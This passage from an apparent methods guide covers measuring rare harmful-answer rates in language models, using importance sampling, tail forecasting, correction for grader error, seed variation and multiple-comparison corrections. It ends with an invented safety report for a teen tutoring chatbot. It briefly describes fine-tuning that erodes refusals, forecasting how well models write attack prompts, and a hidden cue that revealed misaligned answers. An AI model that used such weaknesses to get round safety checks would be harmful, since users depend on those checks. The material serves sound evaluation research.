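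A more skillful test can achieve what a longer one can't. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative numbers, that a team of testers has a 90% chance of provoking a failure in a model with a dangerous flaw and a 10% chance in an acceptable model. If the team provokes no failure, the odds that the model has the flaw drop by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this at p = 0.1%. But if the team would succeed 90% of the time against either model, the same result provides no evidence about whether the model has the flaw. Readers therefore need to know the team's success rate against flawed models. Companies can measure it on a model that has the flaw, but according to Kaur, almost none publish the result.

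### Sampling the same prompt 10,000 times

Llama-3.1-8B, mentioned earlier, is not the only model with failures that a single response per prompt usually misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives the share of 313 plainly worded harmful requests that produced a harmful answer from five open models:

| Model | One response | At least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
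| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The columns differ in sampling method as well as number of samples. The single responses used each model's most likely words, while the 10,000 used random sampling at temperature 1. A grader's occasional false alarms also add up over so many responses.

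The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples it gave them to more. This can happen because the chance of at least one failure in k responses is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which rises quickly with k even when p is small. Suppose model A always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B fails once in 1,000 responses on half of all prompts:

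| Responses per prompt | Prompts with a failure, model A | Prompts with a failure, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% |

Model B is safer for people who ask once, and model A is safer against someone who keeps trying.

### Importance sampling

Sampling every prompt 10,000 times is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing responses from a different model, called the proposal, that fails more often, and then correcting for the difference. For k responses x₁ to xₖ from the proposal, the estimated failure probability of the original model is

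p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, and P and Q are the probabilities that the original model and the proposal give to that response. The ratio P/Q is the response's weight.

Take an invented prompt with only three possible responses:

| Response | P (original) | Q (proposal) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.80 | not needed |
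| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.10 | 0.0008 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

If 500 responses from the proposal include A 52 times and B 48 times, the estimate is

(52 × 0.0008 + 48 × 0.0002)/500 = 0.000102

The original model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.0001, so a sample of 500 responses would have a 95% chance of containing none.

The method works only if the proposal can produce every harmful response that the original can, and it works well only if none of them is very rare under the proposal. Suppose the proposal gave answer B with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.10. B's weight would be 0.2. In 95% of runs B would never appear, and the estimate would be about 0.00008, with no sign that anything was missing. In most of the other runs B would appear once and raise the estimate to about 0.00048, nearly five times too high. The average over many runs would still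 be correct, but an evaluator usually has only one run.

The proposal in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* is an altered version of the same model that gives harmful answers more often. The researchers blended it with the original to keep the weights from growing too large, and used a tenth of the requests to choose the best blend. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

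The evidence is weaker for lower probabilities, because the ordinary estimates used to check the method came from 10,000 responses per request. If ten of those are harmful, the 95% interval for the true probability already runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

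Extrapolation may need even fewer responses. Pernice and Aranguri measured how often failures occurred in less safe relatives of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and extended the trend to the model itself. They used this to look for prompts that produced no failures in 100 responses but would produce at least one in 100,000. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. It also beat importance sampling, but the proposal distribution used for importance sampling had not been tuned for the task, so that method was not at its best. They warn that the trend may not hold for other models, and that the method requires a related model in which the failure is common.

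These methods measure failures on prompts that the evaluator already has, and slightly different prompts can give very different results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used a language model to reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. In one case, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for the worst rewording. An evaluator therefore also has to search for the prompts on which a model fails.

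### Finding the weak spots of a nearly perfect model

Importance sampling can help with this search too, if the evaluator can build prompts from interchangeable parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with nine school mathematics problems. They turned each problem into a template and varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions. To filter out random slips, they counted a failure only when the majority vote over several answers was wrong.

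The failures were far from evenly spread. On a problem about colored balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers used such patterns to choose what to test:

1. Sample versions of the problem at random and record which ones the model fails.
2. Raise the probability of the names and numbers that appear in the failures, and sample again.
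3. After ten rounds, mix in some purely random sampling so that no version has a probability of zero.
4. Estimate the overall failure rate, with each failure weighted by its original probability divided by its new one.

The saving ranged from nothing to a factor of 156, and was greatest where failures were most concentrated. On one template, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but the worst failed 2.4 times as often as the best.

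An evaluator could try the same approach on safety by varying a request's topic, language and stated purpose. Kim and colleagues tested only small models on arithmetic, so it is unknown whether the approach would save as much here. Their procedure also needs a few failures in the early rounds to learn from. It would find a hidden cue, such as the coding template that revealed misaligned answers in GPT-4o, only if that cue was among the parts the evaluator varied.

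### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even a good search covers only a tiny fraction of the prompts that a popular model will receive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a much smaller test to predict how bad the worst of those prompts would be.

They relied on extreme value theory, which does for the largest of many values roughly what the bell curve does for averages. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assumed the one called Gumbel. In their version, each prompt's failure probability p becomes a score

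ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts S that score above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(The paper prints this with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line above it.) Converting the score back into a probability gives a forecast for the worst of n prompts.

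Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The slope a is then about −8, and each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by 0.75:

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably show no failures, yet one prompt in 100,000 is forecast to fail at least 2% of the time.

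Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

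The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts outside the 72% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but much lower than the probability of the model giving any harmful answer at all. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5.

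The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, so the experiments do not show what happens when users change their behavior or attackers adapt. The models date from 2024, and the largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. Forecasts for a widely used chatbot would have to extrapolate much further.

### Does the shape of the tail differ between models?

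Some researchers compare the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly failures become rarer as their severity increases. Two 2026 papers reached opposite conclusions about whether this shape differs between models.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, gave 10,000 factual questions to 21 open models and scored the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication). The paper borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes:

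log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

Here N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. A small b means that severe errors are common relative to mild ones. Wang reports that, using human scores, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b. Using scores from language models, the count was 31.

The paper's main example does not support this conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of questions, and their values of b were 0.66 and 1.12. DeepSeek-V3.2 should therefore have made more of the severe errors, but Wang's own counts per million answers show otherwise:

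| Severity at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

The likely reason is that Wang's method sets a different starting severity for each model. In the full results, the fit starts at 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so mild errors dominate it, and at 2.5 for Ministral-14B. When every model has the same starting severity, 22 pairs differ with a start at 1.5, 38 at 2.0, 27 at 2.5 and only 2 at 3.0, where few errors remain.

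Wang's data better support the simpler claim that 58 pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly in how often they made errors of severity 3 or more. This comparison uses a fixed threshold, so it requires no assumption about the tail's shape, although the language models that scored the answers often rated errors as more severe than they were.

Zhou tested a narrower claim about toxicity, using four open models that each completed 30,000 prompts. The question was whether two models with practically the same mean and the same expected shortfall for the worst tenth could still differ in tail shape. Zhou measured shape with the tail index, which is zero for a tail that shrinks exponentially and positive for a heavier one. Rules fixed before the main runs required enough data, a good fit and a stable result across nearby thresholds. They caught three false findings:

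- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.
- All four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with indexes of 0.9 to 1.2. This was an artifact of a toxicity score that cannot exceed 1. On a scale without that ceiling, the indexes were between −0.18 and 0.
- One pair of models differed at one of five thresholds, but not at the others.

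No pair passed, so the comparison detected no effect. This is weak evidence that tail shapes are the same, because only one of the six pairs was similar enough in mean and expected shortfall to count. That pair's difference was 0.095, just under Zhou's minimum of 0.10. The final comparison also used only the top 1% of scores, or about 300 per model, which is below the protocol's minimum of 500. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model.

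The papers do not directly contradict each other. Wang matched models only on error rate, so matched models could still differ in average severity, and factual errors may behave differently from toxic language. But Wang's slopes change so much with starting severity that they would probably fail Zhou's stability rule. For now, the share of responses above a few fixed severity levels is more reliable than any estimate of tail shape.

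### Estimating a difference between two tails

All of these methods estimate one model's tail at a time. Measuring an intervention's effect requires two such estimates, and both contribute error. If each failure rate has a standard error of 30% of its value, their ratio has a standard error of about 42%, and its 95% interval runs from less than half the estimate to more than double it. To detect a doubling of the failure rate with 80% power, each rate's standard error has to be about 17% or less.

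Forecasts are much less precise than this. Jones and colleagues used theirs to predict which of two models would write the more effective attack prompt on a fixed budget. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always naming the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. The study compared models that write prompts, not two versions of a target model, but it suggests that forecasts can reveal only very large changes.

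A test tuned on the old version favors the new one, just as a set of hard prompts that the old version failed does. Suppose an evaluator takes 9,000 prompts from topics where the old version fails and 1,000 from ordinary traffic. The intervention fixes the old failures but creates a new kind elsewhere, at a rate of 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 ordinary prompts triggers the new failure, in which case the evaluation will show only improvement.

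Kim and colleagues avoided this by learning a separate sampling distribution for each model. An evaluator could go further and pool the two, drawing half of the prompts from each distribution and sending all of them to both versions. If P is a prompt's probability in ordinary use, its weight is

P/(½Q_before + ½Q_after)

The pooled weight is at most twice the weight that either distribution would give on its own, so pooling has only a small downside, and it tests each version on inputs where the other is weak.

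The same idea works for responses to a single prompt. One set of k responses from a shared proposal gives an estimate of the change in the failure probability:

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × [P_after(xᵢ) − P_before(xᵢ)]/Q(xᵢ)

None of these papers applies its method to a model before and after an intervention, so both adaptations still need testing. The second also requires a proposal that readily produces the harmful answers of both versions. A proposal based only on the old version might almost never produce the harmful answers that the intervention introduced, so the estimate would usually miss the increase.

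## Ruling out grader error and chance

Graders make mistakes, and when real failures are rare, the mistakes can outnumber them. Small counts also vary by chance, so an evaluator who examines many categories will nearly always find one that seems to have changed.

### When most alarms are false

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of safe responses that it flags. If π is the true failure rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the reported failure rate is

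p = sπ + f(1 − π)

Take a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | True failure rate | False positive rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 0.1% | 1% | 1.09% |
| After, if failures double | 0.2% | 1% | 1.18% |
| After, if only the writing style changes | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.59% |

At a true failure rate of 0.1%, about 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms. Doubling the real failures therefore raises the reported rate by only 8%. A new style that confuses the grader slightly more often raises it by 46%, although the model is no less safe. The same grader would be adequate for common failures, since a doubling from 10% to 20% would appear as a rise from 9.9% to 18.8%.

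False alarms also add noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, an evaluator needs about 222,000 responses per version with this grader, compared with about 23,500 with a perfect one.

Style can strongly affect graders. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 language models pairs of responses that were identical except that one began with an apology and a refusal, and asked which was safer. The right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97% for the apologetic version, while Command R had a net preference of 49% for the original. In a more realistic comparison of responses from two different models, adding the apology to one model's responses shifted the result by up to 15 points. These graders are from 2024 or earlier, but safety training often teaches a model to apologize, so a similar bias could distort measurements of its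 effect.

A grader can agree well with human labels and still have this problem. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the graders that agreed most with people were not necessarily the hardest to fool. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons in which nothing had changed. On rating scales, tests on the raw grades gave the most false alarms when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on most measures, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent grader adds little noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. For pass or fail marks, better agreement reduced false alarms but did not eliminate them.

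### Correcting the reported rate

An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

π = (p − f)/(s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model graders, estimating s and f from a sample that people have also labeled. For the first row of the table, the correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is correct.

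For rare failures, the correction subtracts one number from another that is almost the same, so small errors matter a great deal. With failures as the outcome of interest, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of responses in the test, m₀ the number of hand-labeled safe responses and m₁ the number of hand-labeled failures. When π is tiny, the last term in the brackets almost vanishes, and the error in f dominates once the test is large. With 1,000 hand-labeled safe responses, the standard error is at least 0.35 percentage points however many responses the grader scores. That is more than three times the true rate of 0.1%.

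The corrected rate can be negative, because a small test or a poor estimate of f can put the reported rate below f. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for a film catalog fell below zero because one error rate was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero, which in that study affects any reported rate below 3.2%. Two versions of a model could then both get a corrected rate of zero even if one fails much more often. The correction also cannot recover failures if the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which the grader flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

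The change between two versions is easier to estimate than either rate, provided the grader makes the same errors on both. The false positive rate then cancels:

π′ − π = (p′ − p)/(s − f)

But if the intervention changes the model's style, it may also change the grader's errors. Applying the old error rates to the last row of the table gives a corrected failure rate of 0.66%, which turns a false increase of 46% into one of more than 500%.

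Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case in which a grader's errors reversed a comparison of two models' accuracy on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which included the true difference but was too wide to show which model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's error rates for each model and the difference between them.

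Labeling each version separately does not solve the problem when failures are rare. With 1,000 hand-labeled safe responses from each version, the standard error of the change is about 0.5 points, five times the 0.1-point increase in the example. Arawjo instead recommends prediction-powered inference, in which experts grade a random sample and the grader's scores are used for the rest, much like the adjustment described earlier. This works well for common outcomes, but at a failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 500 responses would contain an average of 0.5 failures.

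The better approach is to have people read every flagged response without knowing which version wrote it. In a test with 10,000 responses per version, the change in style would raise the number of flags from 109 to 159. Careful readers of all 268 flagged responses would confirm about nine failures in each group, and the apparent increase would disappear. This approach still assumes that the grader misses about the same share of real failures in both versions, so readers should also check some of the unflagged responses. If the grader missed only a few failures, finding them would take a large sample.

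### A rise that readers confirmed at a smaller size

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, ran this kind of check on a fine-tuned model. They trained Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They sent it 291 harmful requests in those languages and in Swahili, and used the Qwen3Guard classifier to flag unsafe answers. They trained the model three times with different seeds, which are numbers that set a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples.

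The share of Korean answers that were flagged rose from 5.2% to an average of 17.9% across three runs (19.2%, 15.5% and 18.9%). The English share changed by 0.9 points (95% interval −1.8 to +3.8). When the researchers left out the Korean training examples, the Korean rate still rose to about 18%, so a company could cause this problem in a language it never trained on.

Before the main runs, the researchers registered three predictions:

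- The Korean rate would rise more than the English rate.
- SafeGrad, a training method meant to preserve refusals, would reduce the Korean rise.
- The model would refuse fewer harmful requests in Swahili.

All three predictions came true in every run. The researchers already knew the results of one run when they registered the predictions, so they count only the other two runs as confirmation. They label everything else exploratory and did not correct for the number of checks.

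They also tested the grader. Its verdicts matched 24 of 30 hand-labeled Korean answers, exactly the minimum they had set, and three other graders did worse. People then read Korean answers from one training run, without being told which model had written them:

| Reader | Prompts | Marked unsafe, before and after | Flagged by the grader, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team member, first reading | 94 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 11 |
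| Team member, second reading | 145 | 5 and 11 | 6 and 18 |
| First outside reader | 225 | 11 and 28 | 13 and 54 |
| Second outside reader | 150 | 26 and 52 | 12 and 53 |
| Third outside reader | 150 | 12 and 39 | 12 and 53 |

Neither of the team member's readings found a statistically significant rise (p = 0.22 and p = 0.07), but all three outside readers, who were native Korean speakers, found one. Prompts on which the grader's verdict had changed were overrepresented in the outside readers' sample. After weighting to correct for this, their estimates of the rise were 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points, or about 40% to 75% of the grader's 14.1.

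The grader also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless prompts, 11.1% compared with 5.6%. If that increase came entirely from the grader reacting to a new style, the average rise on harmful requests would shrink from 12.7 points to 7.2. This adjustment is rough because the harmless prompts were written to look dangerous, the fine-tuned model may have answered more of them, and nobody read the answers. In a separate experiment that trained the model to summarize news, the flagged rate for Korean answers to harmful requests rose 4.5 points with no increase on harmless prompts, so a reaction to style can't easily explain every rise.

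Results for a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1, were less clear. By the grader's labels, the Korean rate rose from 19.2% to 40.3%. But the team member marked 83 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 84 after, and the first outside reader found no significant rise. The other two outside readers found a significant rise on a smaller set of 50 prompts. Nikkumbh and colleagues call the rise likely but not established.

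The human readings also have weaknesses. The team member knew which result to expect and could often guess from an answer's length which version of the model had written it. The researchers accepted the first outside reader's marks in a form that the registered plan had ruled out, and they did not register the other two outside readings. The researchers disclose all of these problems. The evidence that fine-tuning made Tiny Aya less safe in Korean is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and no person read answers from the other two training runs.

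The study also tested a remedy by adding five copies of each of 47 refusals from the original model to the training data. This lowered the Korean rate to 6.2% in the two runs the researchers use for this comparison. Nobody read those answers, so part of the improvement could come from the grader's reaction to refusal phrases, as with the graders that preferred an apology.

### Differences between training runs

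The intervals around these Korean results come from a bootstrap over prompts, which treats the three trained models as fixed. More prompts would narrow the intervals, but we would learn nothing about what a fourth training run would produce.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this variation in 150 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of harmless instructions, with five seeds each, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then tested each checkpoint on the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Fine-tuning on the original collections always made these models comply more often, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, after four passes, Llama complied with 73% of requests with one seed and 82%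 with another. Random sampling of the answers also contributed to that gap, since repeated tests of a single checkpoint gave different results.

Training length also affected the results. With the original collections, compliance rose or stayed at its higher level as training continued. The remaining 50 checkpoints came from training Llama on its own answers to the same instructions. With one collection, this made the model safer after one pass but slightly less safe than the original model by the end, so an evaluator who tested only one checkpoint could have reported either result. In *Lost in Refusal*, the Korean rise was smaller with longer training. It was 21.0 points with half as much training, 14.1 in the same run at the normal length, and 11.3 with twice as much. Each figure comes from a single run, so the pattern could be chance.

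In a small test, the random seed can affect the score as much as the method does. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports overall scores of 72 and 81 for two training runs of the same safety configuration, and 82 for a competing method. Judged by the first run alone, the competitor looks clearly better, but the second run is roughly tied with it.

The effect of retraining also depends on which stage of training is repeated. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models and compared how often they complied with adversarial requests. Differences in the original training data accounted for 49% of the variation between models, separate pretraining runs on the same data for 32%, and the order of examples in fine-tuning for 19%, all with wide margins of error. Changing only the fine-tuning order hardly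 affected which prompts caused failures (a correlation of 0.98), but a new pretraining run changed them noticeably (0.81). A list of prompts that cause failures may therefore remain useful after fine-tuning is repeated but be much less useful for a newly pretrained model.

An evaluator with k training runs can add the two sources of uncertainty, as *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) does in a study of deepfake detectors:

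SE² = variance from redrawing prompts + (variance between runs)/k

In *Lost in Refusal*, the Korean rate rose by 14.1, 10.3 and 13.7 points across the three runs, with a variance of 4.4 between them. The published interval of 8.9 to 16.7 implies a variance of about 4.0 from the prompts. Together they give a standard error of √(4.0 + 4.4/3), or 2.3 points, and an interval of about 7.9 to 17.5 after allowing for the small number of runs. The measured rise is still clear, but this interval does not include grader error.

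Three training runs are often too few to distinguish a real effect from chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times and got accuracy scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They calculate that detecting a difference of 6.3 points between two training methods would take about 11 runs of each, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. Few teams have the budget for that many runs. *SHARD* (2026), a study of safety training, sampled new answers from the same trained models rather than retraining them, and acknowledges that this is not a substitute.

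Arawjo found that bootstrap confidence intervals were usually too narrow for tests with fewer than 100 cases, and rare categories often have fewer than that. For a single failure rate, the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, worked better.

### Searching many categories

If an intervention has no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests at the 5% level is

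1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. Tests that share responses usually lower this chance somewhat, but their false alarms tend to cluster, as they do for neighboring quantiles.

Family-wise corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm. The simplest, Bonferroni, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a p-value must be at most 0.0025. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. It offers the same protection and never finds fewer changes than Bonferroni.

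False-discovery corrections limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes. For 20 tests and a 5% limit, the Benjamini-Hochberg method orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the i-th with 0.05 × i/20, and keeps every result up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

Suppose five of 20 p-values are below 0.05: 0.001, 0.0026, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03. Bonferroni keeps one, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. With large effects the choice matters less. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), 1,798 of 2,496 tests were significant before correction, 1,400 with Holm and 1,347 with Bonferroni. (For a whole quantile curve, a simultaneous confidence band does the same job as a family-wise correction.)

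Preregistration and fresh tests work differently:

| Method | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Choosing the main result after seeing the data | Unexpected findings need another test |
| Family-wise correction | Almost any false alarm | Misses many real changes |
| False-discovery correction | A long list made up mostly of false alarms | Some reported changes will still be false |
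| Fresh test set | Mistaking a lucky result for a real change | More prompts and more grading |

Preregistration works best when the evaluator knows which failure to worry about. A long list of preregistered tests still needs a correction for multiple comparisons. A false-discovery-rate correction suits a broad search for side effects, where a few false leads are acceptable.

A fresh test set is the most convincing way to confirm an unexpected finding. An evaluator can search freely in one set of prompts, pick the most worrying change, and run a single test of it on new prompts at the ordinary 5% level. This also gives a fairer estimate of the effect's size. Splitting each prompt's responses into two halves, as described earlier and as Chang and colleagues did, removes only the chance error from sampling responses. New prompts are needed to show whether the finding extends to the rest of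 the category.

### When a severe change is not significant

Strict corrections for multiple comparisons make evaluators more likely to miss a real change. Suppose a category of severe failures has 300 prompts, and after an update the model fails five that it used to pass and passes none that it used to fail. McNemar's test gives p = 0.06, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. If the evaluator applies a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories, even nine new failures would not be significant.

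The result is compatible with new failures on nearly 4% of such prompts, so it would be wrong to conclude that the update did no harm. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a result that is not significant after correction does not show that the effect is zero.

In the team member's second reading of the Korean answers, the number rated unsafe rose from 5 to 11 (p = 0.07). Someone who treated that p-value as proof of safety would have dismissed a rise that three other readers later confirmed. The study also does not show that English was unaffected, because the interval for the English result includes an increase of 3.8 points from a starting rate of 6.9%, and English refusals fell by 5.3 points.

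A developer who wants to claim that an update is safe can take on the burden of proof by setting the largest acceptable increase in failures in advance and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie below it. This takes many prompts when failures are rare. By the rule of three, a test of 300 prompts could rule out new failures on more than 1% of prompts only if none of the 300 produced one.

The amount of evidence required should depend on the decision. Checking a false alarm about a severe failure may take a day of reading and retesting, while missing a real failure can hurt people. It therefore makes sense to investigate every apparent increase in the most severe categories, whatever its p-value, and to apply the strict corrections only to public claims about how much the rate changed. One confirmed response proves that a severe failure is possible, but not that the update made it more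 common.

### The order of the checks

Grader error should come first, because a larger sample does not remove it and can make a false result look more convincing. The other checks run roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Confirm that both versions had the same prompts, settings and grader, and run the old version again to see how much changes by itself.
2. Have people read the flagged responses and a sample of the others without knowing which version wrote them. If they confirm a severe new failure, hold the release while the remaining checks continue.
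3. Grade both versions' answers to harmless prompts. A rise there suggests that the grader may be reacting to style.
4. Estimate the grader's error rates for each version, and correct the failure rates if they are high enough for the correction to be stable. Otherwise, compare the numbers of failures that people confirmed.
5. Count every category, threshold and quantile examined, including those that showed nothing, and apply the planned correction.
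6. Test the most important changes again, first with new responses to the same prompts and then with new prompts.
7. If the claim is about a training method, repeat the training with several seeds and grade every run in the same way.

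## Writing the report and judging one

These checks produce more results than most readers will look at. The report format proposed here presents them in a fixed order: the average effect and its weights, counts for each category at several severities, quantile effects, new and repaired failures, upper bounds for failures that never occurred, and grader checks. The following example uses invented results for the homework chatbot for teenagers, whose evaluation plan appeared earlier.

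### A filled-in report

The company fine-tuned the chatbot once on tutoring conversations, then sent the same prompts to the old and new versions. The report opens with failures per 100,000 messages, weighting each category by its share of traffic:

| Severity score | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 669 | 327 | −342 (−540 to −145) |
| At least 2* | 18.7 | 15.5 | −3.2 (−9.0 to +2.6) |
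| 3* | 2.3 | 2.7 | +0.4 (−1.4 to +2.2) |

(*These rows cover only the three sensitive categories, because neither version gave such a response anywhere else.)

The first row shows the average effect, which alone would support the headline that fine-tuning halved the failure rate. The next table gives the underlying counts. As planned, each version produced 15,000 responses in each sensitive category and 5,000 in "everything else".

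| Category (share of traffic) | At least 1 | At least 2 | 3 | Change at 2 or more, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm (0.2%) | 600 → 600 | 120 → 360 | 15 → 90 | +1.6 (+0.5 to +2.7) |
| Sexual content (0.5%) | 900 → 450 | 225 → 105 | 15 → 6 | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.3) |
| Dangerous or illegal acts (0.8%) | 750 → 525 | 180 → 135 | 30 → 24 | −0.3 (−0.9 to +0.3) |
| Everything else (98.5%) | 30 → 14 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | none seen |

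The chatbot failed on self-harm exactly as often as before, but three times as many responses scored at least 2 and six times as many scored 3. Severity 2 was the main outcome in the plan, so the company corrects for three main comparisons. The rise in severity on self-harm (p = 0.004) is still significant after that correction.

The quantile plot for self-harm shows how the probability of scoring at least 2 changed across prompts. The effect is zero for the safest three quarters of prompts and mostly −2 points from there to the 0.94 quantile. At the 0.95 quantile, the probability rises from 4% to 20%, an effect of +16 points, and slightly further up the effect is +40 points.

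The 95% interval at the 0.95 quantile is wide, from −2 to +40, because only 15 prompts lie above that quantile. This makes the estimate a poor basis for a decision. A developer who delays a release whenever an extreme quantile moves will mostly be reacting to noise, and every delay keeps the old version, with its ordinary failures, in use for longer. The noise is a weaker reason to ignore the tail, since the count of responses scoring at least 2 comes from the same data and its interval excludes zero. Leaving noisy results out of the report would also encourage readers to assume that nothing had changed. It is sensible to respond first with steps that take little effort, such as sampling the worst prompts again.

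The company did this after finding that the increase came from very few prompts. On 18 of the 300 self-harm prompts, the old version scored at least 2 in no more than 10% of responses, and the new version did so in at least 20%. These 18 prompts produced 350 of the 360 responses in the table. In fresh samples, 37% of the new version's responses to them scored at least 2, compared with 39% at first. Most of the 18 prompts mention a school assignment, so the tutoring data may have taught the chatbot to treat anything presented as homework as harmless.

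In the "everything else" category, fine-tuning repaired 21 failures and introduced 5. Two runs of the old version differed on 24 prompts, 13 in one direction and 11 in the other. Chance alone would therefore produce about as many changed results as fine-tuning did, but not such a large imbalance between repaired and new failures.

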